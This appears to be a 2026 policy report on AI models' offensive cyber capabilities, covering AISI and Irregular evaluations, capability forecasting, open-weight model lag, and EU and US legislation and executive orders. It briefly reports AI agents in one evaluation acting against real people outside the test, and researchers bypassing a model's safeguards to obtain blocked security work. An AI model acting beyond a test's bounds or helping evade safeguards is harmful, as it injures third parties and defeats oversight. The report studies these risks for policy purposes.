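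The range is easier than a real target because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The range had stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same results.

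*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its predecessor's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Some tests are still hard enough to measure further progress. The security company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". This spread of scores is more useful for measuring the next few models than a perfect result on Zero Energy.

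Dangerous tests can also stop altogether. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside the test. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and did not announce that most work could resume until October 1, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government that relies on one institute for its measurements should expect similar gaps.

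### Why the estimates can be wrong

The choice of tasks affects how fast AI capability appears to grow. In January 2026, METR enlarged its software test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated its estimates for the same models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The trend line became steeper because the estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent.

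Data on how long tasks take people are another weak point. METR had doubled its stock of long tasks (eight hours or more) to 31, but had timed people on only 5 of them. Statistical choices add a smaller error. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20 percent, or about six weeks of progress.

Even a perfect measurement of these tasks would leave out much of what an attacker has to do. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that the field was "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. The tests could overstate or understate the danger. Live defenders would make an attack harder, but an attacker can try thousands of targets and needs only one to be weak.

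Models score higher with more test-time compute, the computing power they use while working on a task. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and found that performance rose with the logarithm of test-time compute, so each tenfold increase produced a similar gain, with no plateau observed. AISI's trend is based on tests limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, while its range tests allow up to 100 million and would probably show better results with more. The low limit keeps models comparable over time, but it understates what a well-funded attacker could get from the newest ones.

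Weak elicitation has the same effect. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example with better instructions or with a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and split a job into steps. On one software test in late 2024, AISI found that the best outside scaffold raised average success by almost 40 percent over a basic one. A developer can also improve a model without giving it a new name. A later version of Mythos Preview that AISI received finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and finished a second range, which the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. A single test soon after release is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of a model's ability.

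### What a slowdown in computing power would do

All the trends so far come from years when AI developers' computing power grew very fast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what would happen if that growth slowed.

In their model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A, so Y = F(AC). Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also need computing power. Slower growth in compute therefore hurts twice, directly through training and indirectly through research. Since both horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive a simple rule:

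growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves and the doubling time doubles.

In the earlier example, if the doubling time stays at 4.7 months for a year and then rises to 9.4, models would reach the 40-hour mark after about 38 months instead of 25. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and projected that models would complete month-long software tasks with 50 percent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

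They checked the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, with some levelling off at the top, but they do not regard this as decisive. A larger doubt is that the theory assumes computing power limits research, which rules out AI systems doing research that could keep progress going without more of it. Someone who expects that to happen soon has little reason to rely on the projected delays. For anyone else, the delays are a good reason not to extend a 4.7-month doubling time into the 2030s.

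### How earlier forecasts turned out

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on January 14. The best measured 50 percent horizon on METR's software tasks was then about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. METR then measured Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. On March 5, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The 12-hour measurement was very noisy and did not refute a median of 24. But the median forecast now allowed for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months, when recent doublings had taken about four months.

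Only a year earlier, an official could have made the opposite mistake by planning for faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. METR measured a little over 2 hours for GPT-5 that month, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

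Broader forecasting exercises have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on earlier questions, expected it in 2035. It happened in July 2025. Surveys of AI researchers can't yet be scored on their main question, which is when machines will outperform people at every task, but the answers change a lot between surveys. The combined forecast gave even odds of this happening by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Neither the tournament nor the surveys were about hacking, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people would have predicted Mythos Preview.

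Individual intelligence-style assessments, like the NCSC's, are hard to score because they express rough probabilities in words. In 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely, not impossible, up to 2027, so one such attack would not prove the analysts wrong. The Zero Energy results suggest this estimate was too low, but the cyber range had no human defenders and the forecast period is not over.

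These assessments can also go out of date quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises an NCSC report of March 30, 2026 on a simulated attack against a company. Over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, for about £65 an attempt, but none had finished it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight days after the report.

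This record is short and uneven, and the people who publish their misses may not be typical. It supports a range of dates better than any single date. Cotra's 80th percentile would have been a safer basis for a protective measure than the median, because being late was the worse error. Greenblatt's case shows why the fastest scenario should not be treated as the expected one.

### How far open-weight models trail

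Frontier forecasts estimate when a capability will first appear. Governments also need to know when it will be widely available, which depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy that no one can recall.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI matched each new open model with the closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, and ten longer attempts at "The Last Ones".

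GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks, a gap of four months. On the cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier, so seven months is not a firm upper limit. AISI treated the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the measured gap may be slightly too wide.

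A model can catch up faster in some skills than in others. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of another Chinese model that July. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the 32-step range, close to Opus 4.6's 16, and finished it once in ten attempts. But on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

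In July, AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made, but by December it had tested one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot AI's model, released in October and with open weights in November, to a closed model from June. It concludes that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one new range Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 completed 2, too few to rank them. A successful attack cost about $42. Neither model could solve Zero Energy.

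The NCSC expects that to change. Martin reports that it thinks open-weight models will probably match the best closed models of late 2026 sometime in 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, and if AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months holds again, a model of similar ability will be free to download between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

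## What AI laws and orders said about future capabilities

A US executive order named automated vulnerability discovery in October 2023, when published tests still suggested that language models were bad at it, and the EU's AI Act mentions it too. The second premise in the case against governments, that lawmakers and officials wrote AI policy without reference to this ability, is therefore literally false. It may still be true that they mentioned the ability but did little to prepare for it. That depends on what duties each text created and whether those duties were in force on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

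### The EU's 2021 proposal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. The *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* took its approach from product safety law, in which a regulator can assess how dangerous a toy or a lift is when people use it for its intended purpose. The proposal would ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, and put few or no duties on most other AI. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary, gives scoring exams, checking travel documents and assisting in surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

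The proposal therefore dealt with the future mainly through Annex III, a list of high-risk uses whose dangers have "already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". The Commission could add uses later, but only within areas already on the list. It also planned a full review five years after the law began to apply.

A general coding model that can find software flaws fits badly into this scheme. Its developer sells it as a programming assistant, which is not a high-risk purpose, and does not intend for criminals to use it to break into a hospital's network. The proposal's recital on cybersecurity (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law) treats AI as the target of attacks, such as corrupting a system's training data or tricking the finished model.

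The Commission called its definition of AI "future-proof" and listed the techniques that counted as AI in a separate annex so that it could add new ones. This would have helped if engineers had started building AI in an unfamiliar way, but instead a familiar kind of AI gained a new ability, which the annex did not address.

General-purpose models already existed when the Commission proposed the AI Act. OpenAI had begun selling access to one ten months earlier, in June 2020, and advertised that customers could try it on virtually any task in English. Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, a timeline of how the Act came to cover these models, notes that the Commission's white paper of February 2020 did not mention them, though that paper came before OpenAI's product.

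### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

EU governments noticed the gap within months, and they first responded by proposing to write it into the law. On November 29, 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU (the body that represents member states), circulated a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2021). Under its new Article 52a, putting a general-purpose system on the market "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. This followed from the logic of the proposal, because a general-purpose system has no particular intended purpose and therefore no risk category. The duties would fall on whoever later adapted it to a high-risk use.

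Lilian Edwards, a legal scholar writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected to this in a passage that Open Future quotes. She argued that the company adapting the model could not inspect its training data or make the developer change it, while the large technology firms that could do both would have no duties.

*General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act should be ready for rapid technological change. It said the Act should cover general-purpose AI systems by default because, as software, they could spread to new areas much faster than the EU could pass new laws. The paper appeared several months before ChatGPT. Critics now make a similar argument about Mythos, although the institute was not making a forecast about hacking.

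The Council changed course that year. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that on May 13, France, which by then held the Council presidency, proposed deleting Article 52a and giving developers some duties if their systems might serve high-risk uses. The Czech presidency that followed kept these systems in scope but left the Commission to define the duties later. The US government lobbied against going further, telling the EU that full risk-management duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" because developers often cannot see what their customers do with a model. Ten European software associations wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act.

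OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Six days later, the EU member states adopted their common position, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence*. The position's provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since September.

Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it could still react. In May 2023, Euronews (2023) reported that two committees had added duties for "foundation models", the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Members wanted rules that could cover "the AI systems of today and tomorrow". The full Parliament agreed in June. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) says that foundation models would still not count as high-risk by default. A separate provision, Article 28b, covered them.

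Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of general-purpose AI systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. Anyone following the file already knew such systems existed, because the Council had been arguing about them for a year before ChatGPT. ChatGPT turned a marginal topic into the most contested part of the law. Even then, much of the dispute was about who in the supply chain should carry the duties, and the capabilities of the next generation of models got less attention.

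By late 2023 the negotiators had a better way to deal with that question. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of November 28, merged the two institutions' texts and created a special class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The draft's justification was that a model's outputs might not be known or understood when its developer released it. This was a real change from the original 2021 proposal, which needed someone to list a dangerous use in advance. The new class applied to the most capable models because nobody could make such a list for them.

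The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Act entered into force that August, more than three years after the proposal.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risks as those that are specific to "high-impact capabilities" and could do serious harm at scale, for instance to public safety or security. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The definition does not mention hacking, but because its standard moves as the best models improve, it could cover an ability that no legislator had thought of.

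Legislators had anticipated this risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "offensive cyber capabilities" among the risks that need attention, and gives vulnerability discovery and exploitation as examples. It attributes the list to international approaches, and the wording closely follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments published on October 30, 2023. A recital guides how courts and officials read a law but creates no duty by itself; the duties are in the articles. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 114 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risks* summarises the main duty, which requires developers of these models to evaluate them, especially before first putting them on the market. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour.

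The details are in a Code of Practice, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused.

The Code lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Its description of cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks and models that make such attacks much easier or more damaging, and it specifically mentions automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation. Signatories must define levels of dangerous capability, decide in advance what risk they will accept, and estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest level they have reached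 so far. The Code therefore requires a forecast, though the developer makes it. The Code also suggests safeguards, such as giving vetted users access to a model first, which is very similar to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview nine months later.

The EU had rules that described the problem well before it arrived. According to a European Commission FAQ on the Act, the duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2, 2025, but enforcement would start only on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers already had a duty under EU rules to test for hacking ability, but the Commission could not yet fine them for ignoring it.

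In the same FAQ, the Commission said its thinking was still preliminary on how to regulate AI agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves. It maintained that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, and that a model's autonomy and access to tools can help determine whether it poses systemic risk. But it had only recently invited bids for technical help in testing agents.

Gstrein and colleagues argue that the Act marks a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, provided that enforcement works. They have a good case on cyber offence, since negotiators settled the Act almost a year before Google's Big Sleep agent found its first flaw in SQLite. But the Act's duties on these models fall on the companies that develop them, so it does nothing to make a hospital install its patches sooner. Other EU law comes closer to addressing that problem, chiefly the Cyber Resilience Act of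 2024, which makes manufacturers responsible for handling vulnerabilities in their products. That law covers insecure products in general and does not focus on AI.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and policing, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to comply, but the standards were late, so the Commission wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were ready, with a delay of at most 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second.

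The final law fixed the start dates for the duties at those limits, December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date is more than six and a half years after the original proposal. Ojanen and colleagues, writing while the Omnibus was still a proposal, thought the Act's claim to be future-proof was "already wavering".

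The Omnibus postponed the duties that depend on intended use but not the duties on general-purpose models, so the delay does not show that Europe abandoned its preparations for AI hacking. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood on July 27, 2026, still classes a model as a systemic risk if tests show high-impact capabilities. A model trained with a large amount of computation is presumed to have them. The Commission can also designate a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel.

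The delay does indirectly harm security. High-risk systems, some of which help run critical infrastructure, must meet robustness and cybersecurity standards. Their operators will wait 16 months longer for these protections, which the Commission wrote with ordinary attackers in mind.

### Executive Order 14110

The clearest evidence against the second premise is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The second of its three examples was "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability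 discovery and exploitation".

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

The order attached several duties and tasks to this idea:

- Companies developing such models, or planning to, had to keep the government informed about their training runs, how they protected the models from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had run on, among other things, "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits".
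- The Commerce Department had to propose rules making US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking.
- The Defense and Homeland Security departments each had 180 days to run a pilot project using AI, such as large language models, to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems, and 270 days to report what they had found and fixed.
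- Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess every year how the use of AI might expose it to failures and attacks.

The third item shows that the drafters saw the defensive use of the same ability as well as the threat, and wanted agencies to start practising in 2024. The order also required the Energy Department to build tests that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, although it tied that work mainly to weapons, energy and infrastructure, not to software flaws.

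The order contains no explanation of why its drafters acted so early. The warnings of the previous five years may have been enough, or officials may have had private evidence. Either way, the drafters didn't wait for public proof, and they chose a measure that suited their uncertainty. Reporting is less burdensome than a licence or a ban, so little would have been lost if the ability had never appeared.

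The order was limited for the same reason. It gave the government a way to find out about new capabilities early, but it did not let the government stop or delay a release, and it did not pay anyone outside government to repair software.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The pilot projects' deadlines had already passed, so the revocation did not undo their work. It did end the order's continuing duties, chiefly the reports required from developers but also the annual assessments of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to put the developers' reports on a regular schedule, but never finalized it.

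The loss was probably modest for Mythos itself, because Anthropic published its vulnerability results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and anyone in government could read them. The reports would have mattered more for a developer that published less. They would also have gone to a named department with a duty to collect them, making the evidence less likely to go unread.

### The state laws

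With no federal AI statute, US states wrote their own laws. Most of these define a catastrophe and require developers to take steps to avoid it, so whether a law covers hacking depends on how it defines catastrophe.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, defined "critical harms" to include mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess before release whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required annual outside audits starting in 2026.

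Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. One of his objections was that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. Had it become law, it would have been the strongest measure in force when Mythos Preview arrived. It might have changed little in that case, since Anthropic chose to restrict the model anyway, but it would have required the same caution from a developer less inclined to it.

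Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

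That condition may exclude the Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. People still made a few of the decisions in each attack, and a court might well find that this was meaningful human intervention. A criminal who uses a model to find an unknown flaw and then exploits it by hand is even further from the definition. The single-incident rule excludes another likely harm, in which attackers use AI to break into thousands of small organisations but no single break-in costs close to $1 billion. SB 53 seems to have been written for AI systems that escape human control, and it is much less suited to AI that helps human attackers.

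SB 53's duties are also lighter than those of SB 1047, and it doesn't let California block a model's release. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are useful for a model like Mythos Preview, which could do harm before any general release.

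New York's RAISE Act also went from strict to mild. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. It did not name cyberattacks, but it covered a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it, which would include breaking into computers. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require safety frameworks from large developers and incident reports within 72 hours.

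Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, three months after the Mythos announcement, so it is not evidence that lawmakers foresaw Mythos. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

### Sorting the texts

The table sorts the texts written before Mythos by how far they prepared for AI-enabled hacking.

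| Text | Did it name AI-enabled hacking? | Status on April 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed the trend** | | |
| EU proposal of 2021 and its high-risk duties | No, it treated AI as a target | Not yet in force, later postponed |
| **Named or covered it without preparing much** | | |
| SB 53 | Yes, if the model acts without human oversight | In force |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Not by name, but it covered autonomous crimes | Signed and amended, not in force |
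| **Prepared for it** | | |
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes, including the discovery of flaws | Revoked |
| SB 1047 | Yes, for attacks on critical infrastructure | Vetoed |
| EU duties for systemic-risk models, with the Code | Yes, including the discovery of flaws | Applied, but not yet enforceable |

Some of these placements are debatable. SB 53 arguably belongs in the last group, because a published framework is a form of preparation. The executive order could also move up a group, since learning about a danger is only the first step towards dealing with it.

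The texts with the most specific language about software flaws were not binding when the ability arrived. Of the six, only SB 53 was both in force and enforceable that day, and its definition of a cyberattack leaves out most of the ways people were then using AI to hack.

The second premise therefore needs rewording, because it holds for the EU only until late 2023 and stops holding for the US federal government in October of that year. If the policy lag is counted from the British NCSC's assessment of May 2025, the US had recognised the problem about eighteen months before the lag began and had already dropped its main response.

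## How governments responded after Claude Mythos Preview

The US president signed an executive order 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is fast for a government. But the order left most of the work to agencies, and the first binding restriction on an AI model came ten days later, under export control powers rather than the order. The table shows the number of days from the announcement on April 7, 2026, to each of the main steps.

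| Date | Step | Days since April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | British government publishes an open letter | 8 |
| May 5 | US announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | 28 |
| May 7 | EU negotiators agree to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties | 30 |
| May 21 | Trump calls off the signing of a draft order | 44 |
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 |
| June 12 | US applies export controls to two Anthropic models | 66 |
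| June 22 | Five Eyes governments issue a joint statement | 76 |
| August 1 | US officials finish the early-access framework but do not publish it | 116 |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord | 175 |
| November 30 | British prime minister calls for human control of AI | 237 |
| December 3 | The six companies accept deadlines | 240 |

### The order Trump nearly signed in May

Until Mythos, the Trump administration had mostly been removing AI rules. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden-era safety efforts. By early May, the administration was negotiating a new arrangement with the leading developers, who cooperated partly to avoid something harsher.

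On May 5, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, test their models before public release. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the department had renegotiated those agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

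The draft executive order would have built on this testing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before they go on sale. Under the much milder draft, developers could choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before sharing it with selected partners, and the text ruled out treating this as a licensing requirement.

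The White House showed companies the draft executive order on Tuesday, May 19, and invited their leaders to a signing that Thursday. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying in. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had spoken with Trump since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

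In the reported objections, some people feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory, or that 90 days would delay products. Others asked whether companies could still share unreleased models with allied governments, and why the Treasury had a leading role in a computer security programme. But the industry and Trump's supporters were both divided. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly supported the draft. More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, had just urged him to make testing mandatory.

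Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later, with the Treasury's role intact. The main change was that the 90 days became 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the industry's latest victory.

Shortening the review window from 90 days to 30 was a concession, but it also made the testing more manageable. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. If all six had needed review and each had used the full window, the government would have been reviewing about six models at a time with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window.

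The withdrawal therefore caused a twelve-day delay and shortened the review period by two-thirds. Frazier and Rozenshtein were more worried about how it happened. Before Trump signed, they wrote that a White House with no settled process would improvise its response to the next dangerous model under pressure, and would probably overreach; an example soon followed.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

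Much of the order, published in the Federal Register, concerns the government's own defences. It gave the officials responsible for military and other national security systems 30 days to make cyber defence a priority. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian systems, also had 30 days to issue binding instructions to federal agencies. CISA also had to help get defensive tools to states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

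The order provided no new money. It directed the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes had funds for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, and the government's personnel office to expand the hiring of security specialists within 60 days.

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that chose to join. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning so that organisations did not duplicate each other's work, confirm that reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. This part of the order best fits the problem Anthropic described in May, when flaws were being found faster than they could be checked and patched. But the clearinghouse cannot require a company to write a patch or a hospital to install one.

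The part that drew the most attention was the process for new models:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, a set of tests whose contents are secret. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of military networks, decides whether the model passes the threshold.
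3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early, so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when trusted partners get the model, although reports often describe them as the period before public release. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. A longer wait would be useful for defence, because a hospital's software supplier needs time with the model, just as the NSA does.

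The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use that section as legal authority to require a licence, but the clause doesn't limit their powers under other laws. Another clause says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company could not sue to enforce the restriction.

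The remaining operative section asks prosecutors to give priority to AI-assisted hacking under existing criminal laws and creates no new offence.

The order does not mention CAISI, which had just signed its new testing agreements, and requires only consultation with NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to explain the omission to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The order relies on security agencies and covers only cyber abilities. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that broader AI safety was not its centrepiece.

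### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Officials had until August 1 to write the framework for early access. On June 12, seven weeks before that deadline, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models, the publicly available Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

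The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to do security work that Anthropic meant to block. A White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, said the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate before turning to export controls. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same work and that defenders did it routinely. More than a hundred security leaders agreed in an open letter. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

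Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days. According to the Commerce Secretary's letter lifting the controls, the company agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, which left out defenders in allied countries.

The next case began on June 26, before this one was over, when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. The company said it did not think this kind of access process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light"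 for a broad launch.

These two cases raise doubts about how voluntary the scheme was. OpenAI may have been willing to wait twelve days, but the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market. The government also had leverage as a customer, because a national security memorandum of June 6 lets it end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

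### The unpublished framework

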